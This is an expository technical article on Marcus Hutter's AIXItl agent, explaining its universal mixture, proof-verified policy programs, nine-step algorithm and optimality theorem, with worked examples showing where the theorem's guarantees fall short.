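# AIXItl: a universal agent bounded in time and program length, and built on proof search

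## What problem was AIXItl built to solve?

AIXItl is a design for a reward-maximising agent that a finite but enormous computer could run. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, published it in 2000 as the computable counterpart of AIXI, his ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and still does as well as possible in it. No computer can run AIXI. The letters $t$ and $l$ stand for the two limits that make AIXItl computable. The first limits the number of computing steps per decision, and the second limits the length in bits of the programs the agent chooses from.

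Hutter first described AIXItl in a long report of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A much shorter paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, followed in December. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2005. The easiest introduction is Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a chapter dated January 2003 on its title page but printed in 2007. The algorithm is nearly the same in the two early papers and the chapter.

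### Agents and environments as programs

An agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent performs an action $y_k$, and the environment returns a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can through some last cycle $m$. Its horizon is the number of cycles left, $h = m-k+1$, including the current one.

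An agent should maximise the sum of its rewards rather than only the next one. In chess, for example, suppose each cycle is one move and the reward is 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at all other times. An agent that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one move over another in almost every position.

The agent and its environment can both be programs. A policy program, $p$, reads the history of actions and percepts and outputs the next action. An environment program, $q$, reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Together, $p$ and $q$ determine every action and percept, including the rewards. Hutter writes $V^{pq}_{km}$ for the total reward $r_k + \dots + r_m$ that $p$ collects from $q$ in cycles $k$ to $m$.

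A designer who knows the environment $q$ can find the best policy by search, and one who knows only the probabilities of various environments can use sequential decision theory to maximise expected reward. Neither method works when nobody knows the probabilities.

### The universal mixture

Hutter took the missing probabilities from a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had proposed in the 1960s. The method uses a fixed universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, so every environment that a computer could simulate can be written as a program for it, which is a string of bits. Each environment program $q$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing $q$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit, about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. Every computable environment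 gets some weight, but simple ones, which have short programs, get far more.

As percepts arrive, programs that would have output something else drop out. The weights of the programs that remain add up to the universal mixture, ξ:

$$\xi(yx_{1:k}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:k})=x_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $y_{1:k}$ are the actions in cycles 1 to $k$, and $x_{1:k}$ are the percepts. The condition under the sum restricts it to programs that output exactly these percepts when given these actions. A different universal machine would change the programs' lengths and therefore their weights, but Hutter considers this effect slight.

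Solomonoff proved a theorem that gives a reason to trust ξ. It assumes that the data come from some computable probability distribution μ, unknown to the predictor. The expected squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of μ, summed over all time, then stay below a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for μ. Since the sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter extended the result to environments that respond to actions. As he points out in the December paper, the predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs, but there is no such guarantee for actions the agent never takes. This is a gap because planning consists largely of comparing those actions.

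### AIXI

With ξ in hand, any policy program has a score, its ξ-value:

$$V^{p\xi}_{km}(yx_{<k}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\; V^{pq}_{km}$$

The symbol $yx_{<k}$ means the history before cycle $k$. The sum is over the environment programs consistent with that history, and each term is the reward $p$ would collect from that program, multiplied by the program's weight.

Suppose only three environment programs match the history, with lengths of 3, 5 and 6 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. One policy would earn 4 in the first environment and nothing in the others, for a ξ-value of 0.5. Another would earn 2 in the first and 8 in each of the other two, for a ξ-value of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625. The second policy ranks higher, even though the first does better in the simplest environment.

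Dividing the sum by the total weight of the surviving programs would make it a proper expected reward. Hutter leaves this division out of the time-bounded theory. The divisor is the same for every policy after a given history, so omitting it does not change the ranking of policies, and the undivided sum has a property that AIXItl needs.

AIXI is the agent that always acts on the highest ξ-value:

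$$y_k \;=\; \arg\max_{y_k}\;\; \max_{p\,:\,p(x_{<k})=y_{<k}y_k}\;\; \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\; V^{pq}_{km}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum is the ξ-value of a policy program $p$. The inner maximum is the highest ξ-value among programs that output the agent's past actions $y_{<k}$ followed by the candidate action $y_k$. The "arg max" returns the candidate for which this maximum is highest. So AIXI performs the next action of the best such policy, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation with one more cycle of history.

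### Why no computer can run it

The mixture ξ can be approximated from below. A computer can run all environment programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and add a program's weight to a running total once that program has reproduced the history. The total never falls, and in the limit it reaches ξ, which makes ξ lower semicomputable (called "enumerable" in Hutter's early papers). But nobody can tell how far the total still is from ξ, because no general method can decide whether a program that has output nothing for a billion steps will ever produce the right percept.

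The same procedure approximates the ξ-value of a given policy program from below if rewards are never negative, as Hutter assumes. But choosing an action requires comparing values, and the comparison is unreliable while either estimate may still rise. If the running total is 0.6 for one action and 0.5 for another, the computer may still find programs that favour the second, no matter how long it has already run.

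This shows only that one natural method fails, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that every method does. Suppose some computable policy is optimal by the standard of ξ. An environment program can then contain a copy of the policy, giving reward 0 for as long as the agent does what the policy would do and reward 1 in every cycle from the first departure onwards. Because the policy is computable, so is this environment, and it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. The policy earns nothing in this environment. As the predictions of ξ along the actual history become accurate, the policy's ξ-value (divided by the total surviving weight and scaled so that constant reward 1 counts as 1) sinks towards zero and eventually falls below $w$. Departing from the policy at that point is worth at least $w$, because it would bring reward 1 in every cycle from then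 on in an environment whose share of the surviving weight is at least $w$. Departing is therefore worth more than following the policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

The proof works for every choice of universal machine, with one qualification from Leike and Hutter. For a single fixed lifetime $m$, there are only finitely many different policies, and the best one is a finite table that some program contains. But no program can output the right table for every $m$ it receives. Settling for slightly worse actions does not restore computability in general either. For at least one universal machine, any policy that always came within a certain fixed margin of the optimum would decide questions that no program can decide.

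In 2000, and again in the chapter, Hutter wrote that AIXI's action is at least approximable, meaning that an algorithm could output guesses that eventually settle on the right one. Leike and Hutter corrected this. When two actions have the same value, the guesses may switch between them forever, and with an infinite horizon, the earlier work's definition of value creates a further difficulty. I would not make much of the ties, since either action earns the same, and their hardness proof for finite lifetimes uses a specially built environment in place of ξ. In any case, an algorithm that reaches the right answer at some unknown time is no use to an agent that must act by a deadline.

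### The obvious repair, and why Hutter dropped it

If the trouble comes from infinitely many environment programs with no time limit, the natural cure is to keep only the short, fast ones. Hutter considers this first. He forms a mixture over models of the environment that are at most $l$ bits long and need at most $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(yx_{1:n}) \;=\; \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(yx_{1:n})$$

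Each model ρ assigns probabilities to percepts, given the actions. The sum is now finite, and each term can be computed within the time limit. As $l$ and $t$ grow, the bounded mixture approaches ξ.

The agent then plans by brute force. It considers every possible action, every percept that might follow, every action after that, and so on to the last cycle. Working back from the end, it averages over percepts and maximises over actions. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible percepts per cycle, this tree of futures has $(|\mathcal{Y}||\mathcal{X}|)^h$ branches at its far end. There are about $2^l$ models to consult, at $t$ steps each, so the cost per cycle is of order

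$$(|\mathcal{Y}|\,|\mathcal{X}|)^{h}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

The first factor is about a million for two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten cycles. It rises to $3.5\times10^{29}$ at the same horizon with thirty moves and thirty replies, roughly the number available in a chess position. Hutter has larger agents in mind, such as one with a video camera that exchanges about $2^{16}$ bits with its environment in each cycle. For that agent, the factor is $2^{65536}$ at a horizon of one.

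A brute-force planner that already knew the true environment, and needed $t$ steps to evaluate its model, would have to search the same tree as the bounded-mixture agent. The agent needs $2^l$ times as much computation as this fully informed planner, and Hutter expects it to outperform any planner that relies on a single model within the limits. He wanted a result of this form, in which one universal agent is slower by a constant factor than the specialists it replaces.

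In chess, the result puts the agent ahead of any brute-force player with a given time per move, but Hutter calls such an opponent "a very poor player". With thirty legal moves in each position, a machine that can examine a billion positions per move can search only about three moves ahead for each side. Good specialized chess programs skip most of the tree, judge positions without playing them out, and reuse earlier work. They are not brute-force planners, so the comparison does not cover them. Even without the factor $2^l$, a guarantee against brute-force planners would be little evidence of how well the agent plays chess.

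Prediction is the exception because guessing the next bit of a sequence involves a horizon of one cycle and a tree with four branches, so acting on a model takes hardly more computation than computing the model. For prediction, the bounded agent's rivals include every algorithm that stays within the length limit and about half the time limit and starts afresh in each cycle. In the December paper, Hutter writes that time-limited versions of ξ suit sequence prediction but have "been shown to fail" for AIXI. The April report, which he cites for this, shows something narrower. The bounded agent keeps its advantage over its rivals, but hardly anyone would want to build those rivals for planning.

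Another weakness is that the bounded mixture is only sure to contain a good model if the environment is easy to compute. Hutter thinks this often holds in classification or in minimising a function, but he doubts it for games against a strong opponent and for the chemistry of biomolecules. Yet acting well in an environment can be much easier than simulating it, as when a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without a model of the air currents.

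### Bounding the policies instead

Hutter's next idea was to limit the policies instead of the environment models. There are about $2^l$ policy programs that are at most $l$ bits long and need at most $t$ steps per cycle. In every cycle, the agent runs them all, finds the one with the best output, and performs its action. This takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$ per cycle. The agent no longer expands a tree of futures, so the factor for that tree is gone. Any planning that a policy program does must fit within its $t$ steps.

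The rival programs now include a chess program with a clever search and a book of openings, if it fits the limits on time and length. They also include programs that store information from one cycle to the next, which matters to Hutter because he doubts that any AI system of practical interest starts from nothing each time.

Hutter calls this a "best vote", in contrast to the "weighted majority" of the bounded mixture, where every model influences every decision in proportion to its weight. Under best vote, one policy program alone determines the action, and another may take over in the next cycle. A single excellent program among a million bad ones is therefore enough if the agent can recognise it, whereas it would make little difference to a weighted majority.

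The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t". Hypotheses are models of the environment, so this describes the fix that Hutter dropped. AIXItl limits the length and running time of the policy programs, but still judges them by the full mixture ξ, which includes environments of any length and running time. The confusion may have started in the April report, where Hutter uses the same symbol for the bounded-mixture agent and the final one.

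The other description treats $l$ as a limit on space, meaning memory. It comes from Hutter, who wrote "space l" in the abstracts of both 2000 papers. But the algorithm in those papers discards programs longer than $l$, and the chapter's abstract has "length l". A length limit does not limit memory, since a thousand-bit program can fill an enormous memory given enough time. Only the step limit bounds memory use in AIXItl, because a machine cannot write on more tape cells than it takes steps.

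### How to tell which policy is best

The right measure of "best" in best vote is the ξ-value, which no program can compute. Hutter instead has each policy program output a claimed value with its action, as a lower bound on its own ξ-value. The agent takes the action with the highest claimed value. Since a poor program could be selected by outputting a huge number, the agent admits only programs for which it has found a formal proof that the claimed value never exceeds the ξ-value.

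A formal proof system consists of a precise language for writing formulas, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A computer can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding its subject. It can also find every proof up to a given length by generating all strings of symbols up to that length and checking each one. For AIXItl, the language must be able to describe Turing machines, so that "this program never overstates its ξ-value" is a formula that might have a proof.

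It is possible to prove things about the ξ-value even though no program can compute it, because the proof has to establish only a lower bound. The ξ-value is a sum of nonnegative terms, so the sum of any few of them is a lower bound. A policy program can run a few short environment programs for a limited time, keep those that reproduce the history, add up the weighted rewards it would collect from them, and output the total as its claimed value.

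## How does AIXItl choose an action?

AIXItl itself only compares the value estimates that policy programs output. Any prediction, planning or modelling of the environment happens inside those programs. Hutter had to specify the form of these programs and the test for admitting them.

### What a policy program has to do

In AIXItl, a policy program must output a claimed value, $w_k$, along with its action, whereas a policy program for AIXI only had to turn percepts into actions. The agent cannot rank the programs by ξ-value itself, because even a brute-force approximation would take far too long, for the same reasons as a brute-force approximation of AIXI's action. Hutter therefore has each program estimate its own value, with $t$ steps per cycle to produce both the action and the claim. A program with a good method for some kind of task can often make this estimate with much less computation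 than a general procedure could.

A policy program must also accept histories that other programs produced. AIXI's formula considered only programs that would themselves have output the agent's past actions. This excluded nothing of value, because for any program $p$ there is another that first recites the past actions and then continues exactly like $p$. Under a length limit, the recital counts. After 1,000 cycles with one-bit actions, it can add about 1,000 bits, which may put the longer program over the limit $l$ even if $p$ is well under it. Yet a program that would have acted differently in the past may have the best action now, and AIXItl has to be able to switch to it. So each program receives the actions that the agent actually performed as part of its input:

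$$p(\dot y\dot x_{<k}) \;=\; w^p_1\,y^p_1\,\dots\,w^p_k\,y^p_k$$

The dots mark what actually happened, so $\dot y\dot x_{<k}$ is the real history before cycle $k$. In cycle $k$, $p$ proposes the action $y^p_k$, which may differ from $\dot y_k$, the action the agent performs. The claim $w^p_k$ refers to the reward in cycles $k$ to $m$ if $p$ chose every action in those cycles, starting from the real history. But the agent may follow another program in the next cycle.

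Finally, the programs run incrementally: each one keeps its memory from cycle to cycle. A program that started afresh in every cycle could not read a history longer than $t$ symbols, because it has only $t$ steps per cycle. An incremental program reads only the latest action and percept. By cycle 1,000 it has had up to $1000\,t$ steps of computing, and it can still use its earlier results. Every program runs this way, including those whose actions the agent has never performed.

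### When a claim is valid

Hutter writes the condition on claims as a formula, VA($p$), for "valid approximation":

$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\;\equiv\;\forall k\;\forall\, w^p_1y^p_1\dot y_1\dot x_1\dots w^p_ky^p_k:\;\; p(\dot y\dot x_{<k})=w^p_1y^p_1\dots w^p_ky^p_k\;\Rightarrow\; w^p_k\le V^{p\xi}_{km}(\dot y\dot x_{<k})$$

This means that in every cycle and after every possible history, any claim $w^p_k$ that $p$ outputs is no higher than the ξ-value of $p$ after that history.

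The condition allows $p$ to understate its ξ-value but not to overstate it. If the ξ-value of $p$ is 0.5 after some history, then claims of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 are all valid there, and a claim of 0.51 is not. One excessive claim makes VA($p$) false, even if it comes after a history that will never occur. The condition has to cover all histories because the agent searches for proofs before the first cycle, when its future history is still unknown.

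A program can satisfy VA($p$) and still act badly. For example, a program that always claims 0 satisfies it whatever its actions are. But the vote selects the program with the highest claim, and VA guarantees that this program's ξ-value is at least as high as its claim. If the winning claim is 0.4, the ξ-value is at least 0.4. The agent may still pass over a better program, because one with a ξ-value of 0.9 and a claim of 0.1 loses to one with 0.4 for both. AIXItl ranks programs that satisfy VA by their claims, and Hutter's optimality theorem uses the same ranking.

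### The nine steps

The algorithm's parameters are the horizon, the length bound $l$, the time bound $t$, and the proof-length bound $l_P$. In Hutter's chapter, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits and read each one as a proof in the chosen formal system. Whenever a string is a correct proof of VA($p$) for some program $p$, keep $p$.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
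3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If the program outputs a claim and an action within $t$ steps of a cycle, leave them as they are. Otherwise stop it, and write the claim 0 and an arbitrary action in their place.
4. Start the first cycle, $k=1$.
5. Run every program on the history so far. From the second cycle on, this means adding the latest action and percept to its input and continuing its earlier computation. Write all outputs to an auxiliary tape, where they cannot affect the environment.
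6. Select the program with the highest claim $w_k$.
7. Perform the action of that program.
8. Receive the percept $x_k$ from the environment.
9. Add 1 to $k$ and return to step 5.

The agent runs the first three steps, the setup phase, only once. Almost none of the strings in step 1 are correct proofs, and almost all of those that are prove something other than VA($p$). A proof shorter than $l_P$ can still count if the checker ignores padding at the end of the string. The formula VA($p$) contains the full text of $p$, so a proof of it is always longer than $p$ itself. The proof search takes far more time than anything else in AIXItl, and if $l_P$ is too small, it finds no proof of VA($p$) for any $p$.

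From step 4 onwards, the agent stops searching for proofs. The verified programs, which are those that survived the setup phase, stay the same for the agent's whole lifetime, and only their claims and proposed actions change. If several programs share the highest claim, the agent needs a rule for breaking the tie. For a similar choice earlier in the chapter, Hutter suggests taking the program that comes first in alphabetical order. When every claim is 0, the tie-breaking rule alone determines the action, which could be anything.

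The algorithm changed little between versions. Hutter required incremental programs in April 2000, but step 5 did not include the instruction to continue the earlier computation until his December paper. Both early versions also explain how the timer works. A program writes its claim and action to an auxiliary tape, and the timer copies them to the output tape only if the program stops in time.

### The claim of 0 for late programs

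The replacement in step 3 is safe only because rewards are never negative. A sum of nonnegative rewards with positive weights is at least 0, so a claim of 0 cannot be too high. If rewards ran from −5 to 5, a late program with a ξ-value of −3 would receive the claim 0, which overstates its value. It would also beat a program that finished on time with a valid claim of −1, so the agent would prefer programs that failed to answer. Hutter assumes throughout that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and he notes that AIXItl in particular needs this assumption.

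The timer causes another problem, which Hutter does not list among the limitations. The proof in step 1 is about $p$ without a time limit, but step 3 then adds one. Suppose a program claims a large reward in cycle 1 because it will open a safe in cycle 2, but it needs far more than $t$ steps to work out the combination. The claim is valid for the program as written. With the timer, the program never opens the safe, but its claim can still win the vote in cycle 1.

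Programs that always finish within $t$ steps do not have this problem, and the optimality theorem compares AIXItl only with such programs. The problem is also simple to fix by making the timer part of each program before the proof search begins, so that VA is about the program that will actually run.

### A program that can pass the test

Useful programs can have proofs of VA($p$) because a claim only has to be a lower bound. Hutter notes in the April report that the ξ-value of a given policy is lower semicomputable, which guarantees a sequence of programs $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ that have proofs of VA and whose claims approach this value.

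One such program, $p_i$, follows a fixed computable policy, such as always pulling the left of two levers. In each cycle, it proposes the policy's action and computes its claim by running environment programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn. It gives each environment program the actions from the history and drops the program if any of the resulting percepts differ from the real ones. If they all match, it continues the simulation with the policy's own actions through cycle $m$ and adds up the rewards. Once an environment program $q$ has output its last percept, $p_i$ multiplies the total reward by $2^{-\ell(q)}$ and adds the result to a running sum. After $i$ steps, it outputs the running sum as its claim.

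This claim can never be too high, because each amount in the running sum is a term of the policy's ξ-value, and the terms that $p_i$ has not reached are zero or positive. The same argument applies in every cycle and after every history, so one proof covers them all. Its length depends on the text of $p_i$ rather than on the number of histories. Raising $i$ from a thousand to a billion adds only a few digits to the program and hardly changes the proof.

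As $i$ grows, the claim approaches the ξ-value of the policy. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy varies from cycle to cycle, so no single $i$ gives that accuracy in every cycle. Hutter regards this as harmless because the agent can select a different program in each cycle.

In the chapter, Hutter makes the stronger statement that the claims approach the highest ξ-value any policy can reach. His $p_i$ searches for the best policy as well as for environment programs, stops after $i$ steps, and outputs the best value found so far with the corresponding action. This construction needs more care than the chapter gives it, because VA compares a claim with the program's own ξ-value, which depends on what the program will do later. If $p_i$ starts a new search in each cycle, it may base its claim in cycle 1 on an excellent plan, fail to find that plan again in cycle 2, and do something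 worse, which would make its first claim too high. The program can avoid this by remembering its plan and replacing it only with one whose claim, given the history so far, is at least as high.

### What it takes to make a high claim

Such a program can claim at most the total weight of the environment programs it has found, multiplied by the largest reward it could still collect, so it can make a high claim only if it finds short programs that reproduce the history.

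Suppose the observations in the first 50 cycles were single bits that alternated between 0 and 1. An environment program that generates the alternation might take 20 bits, for a weight of about one in a million. Another that lists all 50 observations might take 70 bits, for a weight of about $10^{-21}$. A policy program that has found only the list can claim a value about $10^{15}$ times smaller than one that has found the pattern, if the expected reward is the same for both. To make a high claim, the policy that has found the pattern must also earn reward in the environment that the short program describes.

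The policy program may find its candidates in any way. It could try all strings in order, use a clever inference method, or have a few promising environment programs written into its code. The proof of VA remains much the same as long as the policy program tests each candidate against the history and never counts one twice.

A policy program also does not always have to run the short programs. Hutter gives the example of computing the digits of π, which short programs do slowly and longer ones do faster. If the percepts came from such a computation, a policy program could run a fast version and still use the weight of the short one, provided that the proof of VA includes a proof that both give the same output. AIXItl can therefore take into account environments that it would never have time to simulate directly. This is an advantage over the bounded mixture that Hutter dropped, which gives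 no weight to a model over the time limit.

### Why the claims shrink

The ξ-value in VA is not divided by the total surviving weight, so the claims tend to fall as the history grows and environment programs drop out. If each observation includes one bit of pure noise, the surviving weight falls by about half every cycle. After 1,000 cycles, the claims are around $10^{-301}$ times the reward at stake.

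The missing divisor does not affect the agent's choices, because it is the same for every policy program in a given cycle. But comparing claims across cycles is meaningless. If the highest claim drops from 0.2 in cycle 9 to 0.001 in cycle 10, this may only mean that the last percept ruled out many environment programs.

Dividing the claims by the surviving weight would remove the guarantee that they are never too high. Suppose a policy has one cycle left, the possible reward is 1, the surviving weight is 0.5, and environments with a total weight of 0.3 would pay the reward. The expected reward is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A program that has found only half of the surviving weight, 0.25, might by chance have found 0.2 of the 0.3 that pays. Its running sum of 0.2 is a valid lower bound on 0.3, but the quotient 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 is higher than 0.6. The quotient can be too high because both of its numbers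 are underestimates, and there is no way to tell which is proportionally further off.

### Two cycles with three programs

A small example shows all of this at work. The agent lives for two cycles, can pull a left or a right lever, and perceives only a reward between 0 and 4. The setup phase has left three verified programs, A, B and C, each of which follows a fixed policy and computes its claim by the running sum described above. Among them, they have found three environment programs:

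- $q_1$ has 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. The left lever pays 1 in each cycle, and the right lever pays nothing.
- $q_2$ has 4 bits and a weight of 1/16. The right lever pays 1 in each cycle, and the left lever pays nothing.
- $q_3$ has 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Neither lever pays in the first cycle. In the second, the left lever pays 4 and the right lever nothing.

| Program | Policy | Environment programs found | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 |
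|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always left | $q_1$ | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 |
| B | always right | $q_2$ | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| C | always left | $q_1$, $q_3$ | 2/8 + 4/32 = 0.375 | 0 (late) |
| **Agent** | | | **left** (from C) | **right** (from B) |

In cycle 1, A counts a total reward of 2 from $q_1$, so it claims 2/8. B counts a total reward of 2 from $q_2$, so it claims 2/16. C counts the reward of 2 from $q_1$ and the reward of 4 from $q_3$, so it claims 0.375. This is the highest claim, so the agent pulls the left lever. A and C have the same ξ-value because they follow the same policy. C's claim is higher only because it includes one more environment program.

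The lever pays nothing. This rules out $q_1$, which would have paid 1, but both $q_2$ and $q_3$ are consistent with the result.

In cycle 2, A has no environment program left and claims 0. B would never have pulled the left lever, but it reads the action and the percept, finds that $q_2$ also gives no reward for that action, and claims 1/16 for pulling the right lever now. C could have made the highest claim, 4/32 = 0.125, based on $q_3$. But C has begun to test a much longer environment program and does not answer within $t$ steps, so the timer writes a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action. B therefore has the highest claim, and the agent pulls the right lever.

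If the environment is $q_2$, the agent receives 1. If it is $q_3$, the agent receives nothing and misses a reward of 4. C's claim in cycle 1 depended partly on the agent pulling the left lever twice, but AIXItl cannot keep following a plan once the program behind it stops producing output.

### Checking claims cycle by cycle

In both the April report and the chapter, Hutter mentions an alternative to proving VA($p$) in advance. The agent could restrict itself to programs that check their own claims in every cycle. Such a program first computes an action and a provisional claim by any method, even a rule of thumb that nobody can analyse. It then tries to establish that the claim does not exceed its ξ-value after the actual history. It might search for a proof on its work tape, or the claim might be valid because of how the program computed it, as with the running sum. If the program cannot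 confirm the claim, it outputs 0 instead.

A proof about one history can be much easier to find than a proof about all of them. But the check has to fit into the $t$ steps of each cycle, along with everything else the program does.

Hutter points out that AIXItl needs no special provision for self-checking programs. It is clear from the text of such a program that it never outputs an unchecked positive claim, so he concludes that VA($p$) is easy to prove for it. AIXItl then admits the program in step 1, like any other.

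He is right about programs that compute a running sum. VA($p$) is harder to prove for programs that search for proofs, because the proof has to show that whatever the search proves is true. If the search uses the same formal system as step 1 and has no limit on proof length, this would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. The program would have to search in a weaker system that the system in step 1 can prove sound.

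## What does the optimality theorem guarantee?

The optimality theorem guarantees that no verified program within the time bound ever reports a higher value than AIXItl does. The guarantee covers only reported values, so AIXItl can report the highest value in every cycle and still earn less reward than one of the programs it runs.

### Ranking programs by their claims

For AIXI, Hutter had ranked policies by ξ-value. One policy ranks at least as high as another if its ξ-value is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. AIXI is at the top of this ranking, but no program can compute it. For AIXItl, Hutter replaced the ξ-values with claims and called the result the effective intelligence order. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

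$$p \succeq^c p' \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; w^p_k \,\ge\, w^{p'}_k \;\;\text{ in every cycle } k \text{ and after every history } \dot y\dot x_{<k}$$

If $p$ always claims 0.3 and $p'$ always claims 0.2, then $p$ ranks higher. But if $p'$ claims 0.4 after even one history, neither ranks above the other, so the order is only partial. A computer that checks histories one by one will eventually find such an exception if there is one, but it can never confirm that there is none, because there are infinitely many histories.

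The order ranks programs by the values they claim, regardless of their actions, so a program that always claims a billion and acts at random ranks above any program that claims less. Hutter treats the order as a measure of quality only among programs that satisfy VA, the condition that a program never claims more than its ξ-value. Among those programs, a high claim requires both a good policy and enough computation to show that the policy is good.

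### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 14 of Hutter's chapter states that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any policy program $p$ that is at most $l$ bits long, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA($p$) no longer than $l_P$. The theorem also gives AIXItl's size and computing time.

Hutter writes only that the theorem is easy to see, and the argument is indeed short. Because $p$ meets all three bounds, the setup phase keeps it and leaves its output unchanged, so $p$ takes part in every vote. AIXItl selects the highest claim in each vote, which is at least as high as $p$'s claim, whatever the history.

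The order used in the proof compares programs that output a claim with each action, but AIXItl writes only an action to its output tape. It therefore needs a claim before it can be ranked, and the obvious choice is the highest claim in the vote. But that claim is about what one program would earn by choosing every action until the last cycle, and AIXItl may follow that program for only one cycle.

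### "Superior" and "effectively more intelligent"

Hutter's summaries of this result differ. In the abstract of his April 2000 report, he calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent than any other" agent with the same bounds, but in the December abstract he calls it "superior to any other". He uses the longer phrase in the chapter's abstract, and "superior" in its introduction and in the summary of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* on his website. The qualified wording came first, and "superior" is an abbreviation of it.

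In the theory of computation, something is "effective" if a computer can carry it out. Hutter uses the word this way when he writes that models based on ξ are "not effective". A reader who takes "effectively" to mean "for all practical purposes" will understand a much stronger statement than the theorem supports. By adding the word, Hutter concedes that he is comparing computable claims instead of incomputable ξ-values. In the body of the December paper, he writes more plainly that AIXItl "has always higher rating" than any program that meets the conditions, though strictly the rating is at least as high. Even the qualified phrase is too broad, because "any other" agent includes all those without a short enough proof of VA.

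Theorem 14 does not imply Hutter's statement, in the chapter's closing discussion, that AIXItl "can do every job as well as the best" agent within the bounds, apart from the extra computing time. For example, a safe might have a random 20-bit combination and allow the agent one attempt to open it. About a million short policy programs each contain a different combination, and one of them opens the safe. But the environment programs for the various combinations are nearly all about equally long, so that policy program has about the same ξ-value as the others and cannot validly claim much more. AIXItl therefore has no way to pick it out, and will almost certainly miss the reward that the best agent for this particular safe gets.

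Hutter's example is different because the agent can check the answer. The task is to decrypt a message, which is easy for anyone who knows the two prime factors of a large public number $n$. He notes that with enough setup time AIXItl could in theory find the factors once and for all. For example, a verified program could contain them in its text. On receiving $n$, the program checks that their product is $n$ and decrypts the message. It can then justify a higher claim than programs with the wrong factors.

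Even a valid claim is therefore only a lower bound on an average over all environments that fit the history, and it does not guarantee anything about the actual environment.

### How the highest claim can lose

A second gap arises because AIXItl can change programs in every cycle. Suppose the agent lives for two cycles on a farm. In cycle 1, it can sow or wait. In cycle 2, it can harvest, which gives a reward of 10 if it has sown and 0 otherwise, or sell the field, which gives a reward of 1 in either case. Let $q$ be the environment program for this farm, and count all claims in units of its weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A policy that would receive 10 in $q$ can validly claim 10, whatever it would receive in other environments, because rewards are never negative.

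The setup phase has left two verified programs, A and B:

| | Action in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 1 | Action in cycle 2 | Claim in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sow | 10 | harvest | 0 |
| B | wait | 1 | sell | 1 |
| **AIXItl** | **sow** | **10** | **sell** | **1** |

In cycle 1, the agent sows because A claims 10. In cycle 2, A claims 0 although its harvest is worth 10, which VA allows. B's claim of 1 beats A's claim of 0, so the agent sells the field and earns 1. If A had chosen both actions, the agent would have earned 10.

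AIXItl still ranks above A in the effective intelligence order, because it claims 10 and then 1, while A claims 10 and then 0. The theorem holds in this example, yet the top-ranked agent earns a tenth of what A would have earned.

AIXItl does not satisfy VA here. On a universal machine that gives $q$ nearly all the weight, its ξ-value in cycle 1 is close to 1, but its claim is 10, so it would fail the test it applies to policy programs in step 1. This undermines the theorem more than the lost harvest does, because claims measure quality only among programs that satisfy VA, and Theorem 14 does not establish that AIXItl is one of them. The winning claim is sure to be a lower bound on AIXItl's own ξ-value only in the last cycle, when no switch can follow. Over a longer lifetime, the agent could start a new plan in every cycle, drop it in the next, and end with nothing, even though every claim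 was valid.

Tight bounds on program length, computation time and proof length would favour programs like A, even though A may look contrived. Before cycle 1 the only possible history is the empty one, so a program can have a high claim for that cycle written into its text, and the proof has to cover only one number. In cycle 2, the program needs a valid claim for every combination of action and percept. The easiest choice is to claim 0 after all of them, which also keeps the program and the proof short. How often such programs would win is unknown, because nobody can run the setup phase with realistic bounds.

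AIXItl would still harvest and earn the 10 if another verified program harvested in cycle 2 and claimed 10 for it, because AIXItl would switch to that program. Such a program could be nearly a copy of A, and a slightly larger $l$ might be enough to admit it.

The agent could also save the harvest by voting only once, in cycle 1, and letting the winner choose all later actions too. By VA alone, its ξ-value would then be at least as high as the highest claim in cycle 1, and on this farm it would earn 10. But it could never switch to a program that justifies a high claim only later, once it has seen more of the environment, and voting in every cycle was meant to allow such switches.

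### When AIXItl earns what it claims

If each verified program meets a stricter condition than VA, AIXItl can keep its vote in every cycle and still achieve a ξ-value at least as high as the value it claims. Neither this condition nor the proof below appears in Hutter's account of AIXItl.

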